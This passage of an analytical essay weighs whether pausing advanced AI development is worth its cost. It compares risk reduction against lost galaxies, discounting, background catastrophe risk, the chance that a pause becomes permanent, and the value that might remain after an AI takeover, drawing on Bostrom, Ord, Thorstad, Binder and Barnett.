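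Small changes in dark energy would not change the loss rate much. Ord explains that as long as the expansion keeps accelerating, the number of reachable galaxies is finite and the results are roughly similar. If the acceleration stopped for good, light could eventually reach any galaxy, so delay would not put any of them permanently out of reach. However, the matter in them might still decay before anyone arrived, or other civilisations might claim it.

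A collapse would matter more, because it would set an end date that a pause could not postpone. Suppose, for illustration, that the collapse came in ten billion years. Using 4/R as a rough guide, a year's delay would lose one part in 2.5 billion, and removing one percentage point of risk would justify a delay of about 31 million years. The same reasoning applies if dark energy instead grows stronger and eventually tears apart galaxies and even atoms.

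### A bound from the age of the universe

A more general argument avoids most of these details. The universe is about ten billion years old, to the nearest order of magnitude, so we should not expect natural processes on a cosmic scale to destroy more than about one part in ten billion of its potential value each year. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on astronomical waste credits this argument to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote a blog post on the subject in 2013.

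Intuitively, if the universe's usable resources were disappearing much faster than estimated, most would already be gone. If one part in a million had disappeared every year for ten billion years, almost nothing would remain. It would be a surprising coincidence if such a rapid loss had started only recently, just as humans appeared. The observed rates at which stars burn down and space expands also seem to fit the estimate.

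This bound is approximate. Ord's shell calculation gives a loss about twice as large, which is close agreement given that the bound is based only on the age of the universe. The bound also covers only natural processes. Rival civilisations could claim territory much faster, and we can infer little from the universe's age about dangers that humans created recently.

At a loss of one part in ten billion a year, removing one percentage point of risk justifies a delay of 125 million years. The table compares this with the other estimates, all for the running example's 20% risk:

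| What delay costs | Share lost per year | Cut in risk that justifies a one-year pause | Delay that one point justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady flow of value for a billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 0.00000008 points | 12.5 million years |
| Outer shell of galaxies, 3/R | 1 in 5 billion | 0.000000016 points | 62 million years |
| Later arrival everywhere, 4/R | 1 in 4.1 billion | 0.000000019 points | 52 million years |
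| Territory, with rivals a billion light years apart | 1 in 300 million | 0.00000024 points | 4 million years |
| Territory, with rivals three million light years apart | 1 in 1 million | 0.00008 points | 12,500 years |
| Christiano's general estimate | 1 in 10 billion | 0.000000008 points | 125 million years |

All of these figures assume that pausing AI for a year delays humanity's departure into space by a full year.

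### What this means for a pause

At these rates, the size of the risk reduction hardly affects whether a pause is better than no pause. Even with rivals three million light years apart, removing a thousandth of a percentage point of risk is more than enough to justify a ten-year pause. If only the outer shell is at stake, the threshold falls to 0.00000016 points, which is far below the precision of any forecast of AI risk.

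Even at Ord's loss rate, the best pause could last decades rather than millions of years. In the earlier example, a pause removes four points of risk in its first year and half as much each year as the year before. The best length was three years at a loss rate of 1%, and it is 28 years at Ord's rate, which is 50 million times smaller. After that, another year of research would remove less than 0.00000002 points of risk, too little to make up for the galaxies lost. A much longer pause would make sense only if research kept reducing risk for much longer.

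As with Bostrom's estimate, the pause's value depends mainly on whether it lowers risk on average. Suppose a one-year pause would either lower the risk by one percentage point or raise it by one. If delay loses only the outer shell, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of lowering the risk exceeds 50.0000008%. If the risk would instead change by only a hundredth of a percentage point in either direction, the required chance rises to just 50.00008%.

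The relative size of the two effects still matters. A 30% chance of removing four points of risk outweighs a 70% chance of adding one, because the expected reduction is half a point. But if the possible reduction and increase are equally large and the chance of a reduction is 49%, even a one-day pause is a mistake.

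## What a percentage point of existential risk is worth

The galaxy-loss thresholds are tiny because removing a percentage point of risk saves a far larger share of the future than a year's delay loses. Critics mostly dispute the value of that saving, arguing that other dangers may destroy the future later anyway, that distant benefits may deserve less weight, or that AI systems that displaced humanity might build something valuable. Each objection would reduce the value of removing a percentage point of risk. But if it also reduces the loss from a year's delay in the same proportion, the thresholds don't change.

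### Danger in later centuries

Surviving AI is worth less if something else is likely to kill everyone a few centuries later. The philosopher David Thorstad works out how much less in *High risk, low reward*. In the simplest model, which comes from Ord, every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future, in centuries of human life, is then

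(1 − r)/r

If existential risk is a constant r per century, humanity can expect to survive for another (1 − r)/r centuries, which is 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1% and four at 20%. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk is worth 0.01/r centuries of human life, or five years at 20%.

Someone who expects high risk in every century therefore has less reason to make sacrifices for safety in this one. Assuming that later centuries will be more valuable doesn't strengthen the case much. Even if the value of a century rose with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now was worth a hundred of ours, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would be worth less than five centuries at today's value.

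Bostrom's 2013 claim about a millionth of a percentage point depends on the assumption that avoiding a catastrophe secures a billion years. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that, at a constant risk per century, humanity has even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long only if the risk is below about two in a million. Many of the people most worried about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% for this century alone.

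The usual reply is that the danger won't last. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a time of perils, in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not learned to control its technology. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the value of safety work if the period is short and the later risk very low. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by two points is worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity will probably never reach safety. Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to devote a lot of resources to survival if the danger ends after a weekend, but to enjoy the time left if it lasts a year.

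Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. Nobody has explained in detail how growing wisdom would cause such a drop. Leopold Aschenbrenner has an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety until risk approaches zero, but it treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists fear new technology. Colonies on other planets would protect against asteroids, but probably not against engineered pandemics or misaligned AI. Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, for instance by giving control to a single power able to manage the remaining risks. That omission matters here because surviving the arrival of AI may make later centuries safe.

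Constant risk is a strong assumption too. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* replaces it with more realistic patterns. In the online discussion of Thorstad's earlier paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one critic argued that killing everyone should become harder as humanity spreads out and its parts lose contact. Another noted that risk must have been low for most of history, so a return to low risk is not obviously more surprising than permanently high risk. Thorstad answered the first critic that risk must keep falling fast, at least exponentially in most models, for humanity to have a real chance of never going extinct, and that someone needs to show why risk would fall that fast.

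Removing one percentage point of existential risk can save many lives in expectation even if there is only a small chance that later centuries will be safe. A reader replying to Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* supposes ten centuries at 10% risk, then a risk of one in a million per century. With Bostrom's population of a billion, the expected number of future lives is about 350 trillion, and removing one percentage point from the first century's risk adds nearly four trillion. If this scenario has only a 5% chance of being right, the same reduction still saves about 190 billion lives in expectation.

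### Costs that don't shrink with the future

The disagreement about later risk need not affect the comparison with lost galaxies. Suppose humanity survives AI and then faces a 20% risk in each of the next five centuries. It has about a one-in-three chance of getting through them, so V falls by two-thirds. The loss from delay falls by the same proportion, because there is only a one-in-three chance that anyone would have used the galaxies that moved out of reach. λ and the threshold for a pause therefore stay the same.

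This changes if delay has a cost that doesn't shrink with the future, such as deaths among people now alive. Let c be that cost per year, in the same units as V, and assume that only a successful launch could have avoided it. For short delays the pause is worthwhile if

Δ > (1 − p)(λ + c/V)T

Halving V leaves λ unchanged but doubles c/V.

Fixed costs in money work the same way. Thorstad's example is a $250 billion biosecurity programme that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie evaluated in 2017. In their most favourable model, it costs between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Assuming a total extinction risk of 20% per century raises this to between $50 and $200. Also assuming that the programme lowers risk only in the present century raises it to between $250 and $1,000.

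For a pause, suppose that humanity stays on Earth for up to a million years, with ten billion lives per century. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that a year's delay costs 50 million lives among people now alive and nothing else. Thorstad's estimates of how later risk shrinks such a future then give these results for the running example:

| Risk in each later century | Expected future lives | Lives saved by removing one point | Delay that one point justifies |
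|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 trillion | 1 trillion | 25,000 years |
| 0.1% | 10 trillion | 100 billion | 2,500 years |
| 1% | 1 trillion | 10 billion | 250 years |
| 20% | 40 billion | 400 million | 10 years |

Extinction would also kill the eight billion people now alive. Including them raises the last figure from ten years to twelve and barely changes the others.

Falling birth rates could reduce the number of future people about as much as a 20% existential risk in every century. Thorstad cites a projection by economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born. If so, removing one percentage point of risk would save 200 to 300 million future lives, enough to justify five to seven and a half years of delay. But the projection covers only biological humans, and Thorstad notes that digital populations designed to expand might come much closer to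 the number that available resources could support.

Space settlement would have the opposite effect if humanity survived long enough to fill the galaxy. If the Milky Way supported 10²⁵ lives per century, four centuries would contain 4 × 10²⁵ lives, and the deaths during a pause would hardly affect the calculation. But filling the galaxy would take far more than four centuries, and with a permanent 20% risk per century, humanity would almost certainly go extinct long before then.

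### Discounting

Policy analysts often reduce the weight of future benefits by several percent for each year until they arrive. At a rate of 1%, a year's delay to AI pushes back everything that follows, so the whole future loses about 1% of its value, however large it is. λ is therefore about 1%, as in the first worked example. The 0.8-point threshold found there is 50 million times the galaxy-loss threshold.

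| Annual discount rate | Cut in risk that justifies a one-year pause | Delay that one point justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.008 points | 125 years |
| 0.1% | 0.08 points | 12.5 years |
| 1% | 0.8 points | 1.25 years |
| 3% | 2.4 points | 5 months |

These thresholds leave out the value of the extra year at today's level. If AI only doubled the value of a year, the threshold at a 1% discount rate would be 0.4 points.

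Discounting thus changes the exchange rate itself, so it matters why later benefits should count for less. We discount money partly because prices rise and goods wear out, but those aren't reasons to discount wellbeing. *High risk, low reward* distinguishes two other reasons for discounting: pure time preference and uncertainty.

Pure time preference gives a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. Many philosophers find this hard to justify. At 1% a year, a death a thousand years from now would get less than 1/20,000 of the weight of an equally certain and equally painful death today.

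The case in favour rests partly on special obligations. Thorstad cites Harry Lloyd's work on these and Andreas Mogensen's on partiality. Parents may put their own children before strangers, and perhaps a generation may likewise favour the people closest to it. This could justify giving extra weight to the living and their near descendants, but it is a weaker argument for a permanent, constant discount rate. People born in the year 3000 and people born in the year 4000 are about equally remote from us, yet at a 1% rate the first group counts some 23,000 times as much as the second. If the discount instead levelled off after a few generations, most of the value would again lie in the distant future and λ would be tiny.

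Some people also favour time preference because it stops the distant future from dominating every decision. This appeals to anyone who finds it absurd to accept a ten-million-year delay in exchange for one percentage point less existential risk, but wanting to avoid that conclusion doesn't show that later lives matter less.

Discounting for uncertainty is less controversial, because a future benefit that may never arrive has a lower expected value. Thorstad suggests that some critics of longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate many present decisions, could rely on uncertainty alone. A 20% extinction risk per century is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.22% a year. If that risk continued for ever, regardless of when advanced AI arrived, a one-year pause would have to remove 0.18 percentage points of existential risk, and removing one point would justify 5.6 years of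 delay. Permanent risk changes how much delay a point justifies because it reduces the value of each later century by a larger proportion, whereas the five dangerous centuries in the earlier example reduced the value of everything after them by the same proportion.

But a constant rate describes uncertainty poorly when nobody knows how large the risk is. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The future lasts about 100 years in the first case and 10,000 in the second, or 5,050 on average, so a year's delay loses only about 0.02% of its expected value. The threshold is therefore 0.016 points, not the 0.4 points that the average yearly risk of about 0.5% would suggest. It is much closer to the figure for the lower risk because most of the expected future lies in the safer case.

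A risk also belongs in λ only if waiting makes humanity more likely to miss the benefits. If a dangerous century will follow AI's arrival whenever it comes, delay postpones the danger without adding to it, so the danger lowers V but doesn't change λ. The 20% risk from AI itself is already in the formula as p, so including it in λ would count it twice.

### If an AI takeover leaves value behind

The basic formula assumes that an AI catastrophe leaves nothing of value. Let v now be the fraction of V that would remain after an AI takeover. The expected value without a pause is

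[(1 − p) + pv]V

A pause that lowers the risk by Δ changes this to

[(1 − p + Δ) + (p − Δ)v](1 − λT)V

For short delays, the pause is worthwhile if

Δ > λT[(1 − p) + pv]/(1 − v)

The threshold rises for two reasons. Preventing a takeover gains only 1 − v of the future's value instead of all of it, and delay now also postpones whatever the AIs would have achieved. (A takeover that preserved 99% of the value would not strictly be an existential catastrophe, so p here is the probability of a takeover.) With p = 20%, the thresholds for a one-year pause are:

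| v | Threshold as a multiple of λ | If delay loses only distant galaxies | With a 1% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.000000016 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.000000036 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.99 | 99.8 | 0.000002 points | More than the whole risk |

If only galaxies are at stake, one percentage point of existential risk is worth about 500,000 years of delay, even when v = 0.99. With the same v and a 1% discount rate, no pause longer than about ten weeks would be worth the delay, even if it removed the entire 20% risk.

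Barnett argued in 2025 that v may be high, and that the standard case for delaying AI depends on an unstated preference for the human species. Another Barnett essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, starts from the utilitarian principle that entities matter morally if they are conscious. Future AIs may well be conscious if functionalists are right that consciousness depends on what a system computes rather than what it is made of. Barnett also compares a takeover to the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone alive dies and others carry on.

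Commenters gave several reasons to expect a much lower v. Children share genes and culture with their parents, so they are much more likely than AIs to care about similar things. An AI takeover might also fill space with machinery with little or no conscious experience. One commenter added that an AI willing to seize control by force would probably be a worse successor than one society had designed carefully. Barnett replied that AIs will be shaped by human data and that economic pressure will favour systems with complex preferences.

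The formula uses the average of v, weighted by probability, so doubt about v, to which Barnett also appeals, does not by itself make it equal to 1. Someone who is 99% confident that AIs would do exactly as well as humans, but thinks there is a 1% chance they would create nothing of value, has an average v of 0.99. A one-year pause then has to remove only two millionths of a percentage point of existential risk to make up for the lost galaxies. The threshold reaches a full percentage point only if the average v is within one 50-millionth of 1.

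A 1% chance that AIs would do twice as well as humans would cancel the 1% chance that they would create nothing. The average would then be 1, and there would be no reason to prevent a takeover for the sake of the far future. If the average were above 1, the far future would be a reason to allow a takeover. But v could also be negative. Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could consistently support delay if misaligned AI would cause immense suffering. If a takeover would be as bad as the full future would be good (v = −1), the multiple in the table would fall from 0.8 to 0.3.

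*Beyond Existential Risk* considers the possibility that the best uses of resources produce over a thousand times as much value as the average of nearly all other likely uses, but takes no position on whether they do. If nearly all value comes from the best uses, v is roughly the share of resources that AIs would be expected to devote to them, divided by the share that humans would. An AI civilisation that didn't pursue the best uses would achieve almost nothing compared with one that did, but a human civilisation might not pursue them either, so v isn't necessarily close to zero.

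### Improvements that don't prevent a catastrophe

A pause might also improve the future without lowering existential risk, and *Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two effects. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if none occurs. An action that changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ gains

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the gain from lower existential risk, and the second is the gain from a better future. Bostrom's maxim covers only the first.

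In the break-even formula, let g be the fraction by which a pause improves the future. For small changes, and with v = 0 again, the condition is

Δ > (1 − p)(λT − g)

With λ at 1%, a one-year pause that made the future 0.5% better would have to remove 0.4 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile, instead of 0.8. If it made the future more than 1% better, it would be worthwhile even if it removed no risk. A percentage point of risk would still be worth the same amount of delay, but a pause could also make up for part or all of its delay by improving the future.

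*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests several measures that might improve the future like this. Governments could prevent any one country or company from dominating the institutions that control AGI. They could also require treaties on the rights of digital beings to be renewed periodically, or temporarily ban claims to resources in space. The essay proposes that people who care about the long term should work on any issue where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. In the running example, that is equivalent to changing existential risk by 0.08 percentage points.

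Such improvements might not last, though the essay argues that advanced AI could make some of them permanent. An AI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly and check each copy against stored originals, so its goals need not drift. Groups that settled distant star systems might also be able to defend them indefinitely. According to the essay, permanent outcomes of this kind are at least as likely this century as extinction. Even a temporary improvement could matter. In Bostrom's steady billion-year model, making life 1% better for a thousand years adds ten years' worth of value, enough to offset a ten-year delay.

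Someone who thinks that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade would reject most of these gains, but would also have less reason to prevent an AI takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that such a person should try to preserve a civilisation of human origin, and that AIs would still be continuing one even if they had killed everyone. If the differences between the AIs' civilisation and ours also faded with time, v would be close to 1.

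## Other catastrophes that could strike during a pause

The galaxy-loss thresholds apply only if humanity survives the pause. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could wipe out humanity before the pause ends, and advanced AI might have prevented it. For anyone who cares mainly about the far future, this risk is probably the biggest downside of waiting.

Let h be the background risk, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than the AI that the pause delays. Suppose that a successful launch would reduce this risk to almost nothing. Each year of waiting then destroys the whole future with probability h, so h takes the place of λ in the break-even formula. Another year of waiting is worthwhile if AI risk falls in that year by more than

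(1 − p)h

With p = 20% and h at a round 0.1% a year, the threshold is 0.08 percentage points. That is five million times the galaxy-loss threshold, so removing one percentage point of AI risk justifies about 12 years of delay instead of 62 million.

The loss of galaxies would outweigh the risk of other catastrophes only if h were below about one in five billion a year. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the existential risk from natural events alone at one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million a year. So even without nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, the expected loss from natural catastrophes during a pause would be about 5,000 times the loss of galaxies.

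### Binder's model of when to launch

Damon Binder made a simple model of this trade-off in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the model weighs background risk, which accumulates, against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. Developers choose when to launch. Humanity achieves its full potential if the system is aligned and goes extinct if it is not. The only aim is to maximise the chance of the good outcome, so how pleasant the wait is does not affect the best time to launch.

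Let S(t) be the chance that humanity survives to year t without launching, and p(t) the AI risk if it launches then. The chance of success is

S(t) × [1 − p(t)]

Background risk shrinks the first factor by a fraction h each year, while safety research raises the second, 1 − p. Waiting helps as long as the second factor grows proportionally faster than the first shrinks. The best time to launch is therefore when the yearly growth rate of 1 − p has fallen to h, which is the yearly test above written as an equation.

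For a worked case, suppose that research removes AI risk at a steady 10% a year of whatever remains. The yearly fall is 0.1p, which equals (1 − p)h when p = h/(h + 0.1). With h at 0.1%, developers should launch once AI risk is down to about 1%. From a starting risk of 20%, that takes 30 years. There is a 3% chance that some other catastrophe happens first, but the overall chance of success is 96%, against 80% for launching at once. Other background risks give these results:

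| Background risk per year | Best delay | AI risk at launch | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 53 years | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9.1% | 84.0% |
| 3% | None | 20% | 80.0% |

Slower research lengthens the best wait and raises the risk worth accepting at launch. If research removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, and the annual chance of another catastrophe were h = 0.1%, the best plan would be to wait 79 years and launch at a risk of 9%.

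At a background risk of 0.1% a year, the longest pause that could be worthwhile is about 223 years, because humanity's chance of surviving a longer wait is below 80%. If safety research stopped making progress, then in the model, launching even a very dangerous system would be better than waiting forever, because a constant annual risk makes extinction certain eventually.

The right time to launch AI depends on whose survival counts. A government that believed it had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year would want to launch once the risk from AI fell to 9%, though humanity as a whole might do better to wait until it fell to 1%.

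### Risks that recur and risks that humanity meets once

Binder's model requires a yearly rate of risk, but some dangers don't build up year by year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, recurs for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, while a step risk comes once, with a particular event such as the invention of a new weapon. Launching superintelligence is a step risk, so a delay doesn't automatically add to it.

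The paper adds up Ord's estimates for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters to get a total state risk of about 0.003% a year. Its guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk, and that each further year of research removes about one percentage point. On these figures, a year of research would remove about 300 times as much risk as a year's delay adds. Even a 1,000-year delay would add only about three percentage points of state risk.

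Step risks from other new technologies are much larger, at about 8% this century on Ord's figures. Their effect on a pause depends on which technology comes first. Open Philanthropy's *Differential technological development* gives an example in which advanced AI arrives in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing, a way of building things atom by atom, arrives in 2060. A nine-year pause would add nothing to the danger from this manufacturing, because AI would still arrive first, but an eleven-year pause would mean facing it without AI's help. If the manufacturing carried a 5% existential risk that AI would have prevented, the longer pause would have to remove about four extra percentage points of AI risk to be worthwhile.

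Nobody knows these dates, so a planner has to average over them. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.08% a year, which is the main reason to set h near 0.1% instead of 0.003%. But the even spread is a weak assumption. Open Philanthropy expects risks from future technology to be small at first, peak later and perhaps decline as defences improve. A short pause now might therefore add less risk than we would calculate from the average, and a long pause might add more.

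Governments could also slow the other technologies. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends delaying several dangerous technologies together while speeding up protective ones, so that during an AI pause humanity wouldn't face engineered viruses or nanotechnology without help from advanced AI. It concedes that this may be difficult to coordinate.

### How large is the background risk?

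Published estimates of h differ by a factor of about 20. The highest comes from a 2008 survey of participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. Open Philanthropy spread the other 14 points evenly from 2015 to 2100, which gives about 0.16 points a year. It then supposed that halving the 5% AI risk would take 20 more years of research, an average reduction of 0.125 points a year. Other risks would add more than that, so on these numbers a delay makes extinction more likely.

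Ord's 2020 estimates imply about half that background risk. He put total existential risk over the following century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which leaves about 0.08% a year for everything else.

The lowest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Its 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of short-term prediction. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median estimate of total extinction risk by 2100 was 1%, of which AI accounted for 0.38 percentage points. The rest comes to about 0.008% a year. The table converts all these estimates to annual rates.

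| Estimate | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Natural events | All risks except AI | Cut in AI risk that justifies a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2008 | 0.01% | 0.02% | – | 0.16% | 0.13 points |
| Ord, 2020 | 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.0001% | 0.08% | 0.06 points |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | 0.007% | 0.01% | – | – | – |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.001% | 0.0002% | 0.00006% | 0.008% | 0.006 points |

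In the running example, where AI risk is 20%, removing one percentage point of that risk justifies about 8 years of delay using the survey's total, 16 using Ord's and 160 using the superforecasters'. Even the superforecasters' total, which is the lowest, gives a threshold about 400,000 times higher than the galaxy-loss threshold.

Only the figures for natural events rest on a long record. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly probability of natural extinction were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%, so a lower rate is likely but not certain. This reasoning can't put an upper limit on the risk from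 nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, because humanity has lived with them for less than a century.

The tournament's forecasters disagreed about where to start when estimating nuclear risk. Most counted no past catastrophes on the scale in question, while others started from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One team noted that such choices could change the answer tenfold or more. Forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities might cause.

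The pandemic estimates are weaker still. Williams reports that the median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was 1.01% among biological-risk specialists and 0.012% among superforecasters, a more than 80-fold difference. Only seven specialists answered that survey, and the organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, so the sample probably over-represents worried people. But superforecasters have proved their skill mainly on short-term questions, and that skill may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

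The totals also depend heavily on dangers that nobody has described in detail. Well over half of Ord's estimate of non-AI risk comes from unforeseen or miscellaneous technologies. Subtracting the superforecasters' estimate for AI from their total leaves a 0.62% risk by 2100, but their separate estimates for nuclear war, pathogens and natural events add up to only 0.09%. They may have had other dangers in mind, or their answers may be inconsistent.

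Ord's 2020 estimates also predate the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord judged that climate risk had fallen but that the invasion had raised the risk of nuclear war. His view of pandemic risk was mixed, because COVID-19 exposed weak institutions but also sped up vaccine development.

### Catastrophes that humanity survives

Many alarming forecasts describe events far short of an existential catastrophe. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median answer was 5%, or about 0.25% a year, and the median among 41 superforecasters was 1%, or about 0.05% a year. Expert forecasts of this kind may be too high. In a 2005 survey that the study cites, the median specialist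 gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, though one decade without an attack is only modest evidence against a 20% forecast.

Using 0.25% as h would greatly overstate the harm of a pause. A war that killed ten million people would leave more than 99% of humanity alive, and as *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, to end the species. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next century and a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from one. On those figures, humanity would eventually recover from about 49 out of 50 such wars. The tournament's extinction figures would understate the harm, because they count only outcomes with fewer than 5,000 survivors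 and leave out a permanent collapse with more.

A catastrophe followed by full recovery reduces the value of the far future very little. Suppose a war that advanced AI would have prevented has a 0.25% chance of happening each year and would set civilisation back 1,000 years. Each year of pause then adds an expected setback of 2.5 years. If the only loss from delay is distant galaxies, this adds 0.00000004 points to the threshold.

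The cost is larger if recovery is incomplete or the survivors handle AI worse. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that a war between great powers could damage the cooperation needed to develop AI safely. If a war raised the later risk from AI by five points, a 0.25% yearly chance of war would add about 0.0125 points to the threshold, roughly a sixth of what an h of 0.1% adds. On the impersonal view, how well the survivors rebuild therefore matters far more than how long they take. (The deaths themselves would matter enormously to the people alive at the time.)

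### How existing AI changes the risk

A pause on more capable AI leaves existing systems in use, and they may make the wait more dangerous. Bostrom worries that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable vast swarms of autonomous drones or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to start a major war.

Biological risks have the clearest estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a similar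 estimate for attacks by a single person. If AI let many more science graduates make viruses as complex as influenza and plan attacks with them, the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far less severe than an existential catastrophe, and the two risks need not rise together. If they did, and Ord's figure for engineered pandemics rose fivefold, h would go from about 0.08% to 0.21%, and the threshold for a one-year pause from 0.06 to 0.17 points. This probably double-counts some of the danger, since Ord's estimate covers a whole century and already allows for advances in biotechnology.

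Safeguards could undo most of the increase. The same experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered this to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Existing AI might also speed up work on vaccines or help detect outbreaks. On balance, Bostrom expects any dramatic change around the arrival of AGI to be for the worse, partly because new medicines take years to test and distribute.

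Governments that want a long pause therefore have a reason to reduce other risks at the same time. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' survey thought that six policies, including a secure crisis network between the leaders of nuclear states, would together halve the risk of nuclear catastrophe. If h as a whole fell by half, each point of AI risk removed would justify twice as much delay.

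Like λ, h should include only dangers that an earlier launch would have removed. Open Philanthropy notes that advanced AI might greatly reduce the threat from biological weapons while nuclear weapons stayed highly destructive, so part of the nuclear risk may not belong in h. (A pause could also make AI itself more dangerous, but that would reduce Δ and leave h unchanged.)

### A pause that never ends

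If humanity can achieve most of its potential only with advanced AI, a permanent ban would itself be an existential catastrophe. Let q be the chance that a pause becomes permanent, and suppose that nearly all of the future's value is then lost. Ignoring other costs, the pause is worthwhile if

(1 − q)(1 − p + Δ) > 1 − p

For small q this is approximately

Δ > (1 − p)q

If p = 20%, a pause must remove 0.8 percentage points of existential risk to make up for a 1% chance that it becomes permanent. It would have to remove the same amount to make up for ten years of background risk at 0.1% a year, or for the galaxies lost over 50 million years. If the chance of permanence were 20%, even a pause that eliminated AI risk entirely would be no better than not pausing.

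These figures fall if humanity could do well without advanced AI. If it could achieve half of its potential that way, a 1% chance of a permanent pause would lower expected value by 0.3 points. If it could achieve 80%, a permanent pause would not lower expected value at all, because launching at a 20% risk has the same expected value. Someone who thinks humanity would probably do well without advanced AI must also expect people to reduce the background risk by other means, since at a constant 0.1% a year humanity would last only about 1,000 years on average.

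Bostrom describes how a temporary pause might become permanent without anyone intending it. People tend to put off immediate risks, so when the launch date arrives they choose to wait a little longer, and they do the same at the next date. This could happen even if everyone's preferences are consistent over time. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation of them may prefer to wait a few decades, then hand over to another with the same preference. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, so he worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. This is a problem for supporters of a strict treaty, because closing off every place where AI development could continue also removes the pressure to resume.

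The natural way to reduce the risk of a permanent pause is to build in an ending. If a leading developer pauses only to use up its lead, the pause already has one, because it ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom also suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. If the suspension lapsed automatically, extending it would require a new agreement, whereas an open-ended ban continues until someone gathers enough support to repeal it. If an end date cut the chance of permanence from 1% to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall from 0.8 points to 0.08, the same as from one year of background risk at 0.1%.

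Governments can renew a fixed-term pause repeatedly. If each extra year of waiting carried a 0.1% chance that the pause would never end, the risk reduction needed to justify each year would double from 0.08 to 0.16 percentage points. The term might also end while research was still removing far more risk than that each year. Exit conditions avoid this second problem by allowing a launch only once a system meets agreed safety standards. Bostrom thinks such rules might be better than an outright ban in theory, but doubts that regulators could state sensible criteria precisely enough. Criteria that no system could meet would amount to a permanent ban.

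## Counting the deaths of people alive today

Bostrom's 2003 paper, the source of the ten-million-year figure, ends with an argument for people who hold a person-affecting view, which says extinction is bad only because of what it does to the people it kills. He gives two answers to how bad that would be, depending on how long people now alive might live.

If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from space colonisation, extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of them. Bostrom puts this in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important without overriding everything else. But new technology might halt ageing within their lifetimes, and they might then live for what felt like billions of years. Bostrom argues that nobody should put the chance of this below about 1%, because technological forecasts have such a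 poor record. Even a 1% chance of so large a benefit could dominate the calculation.

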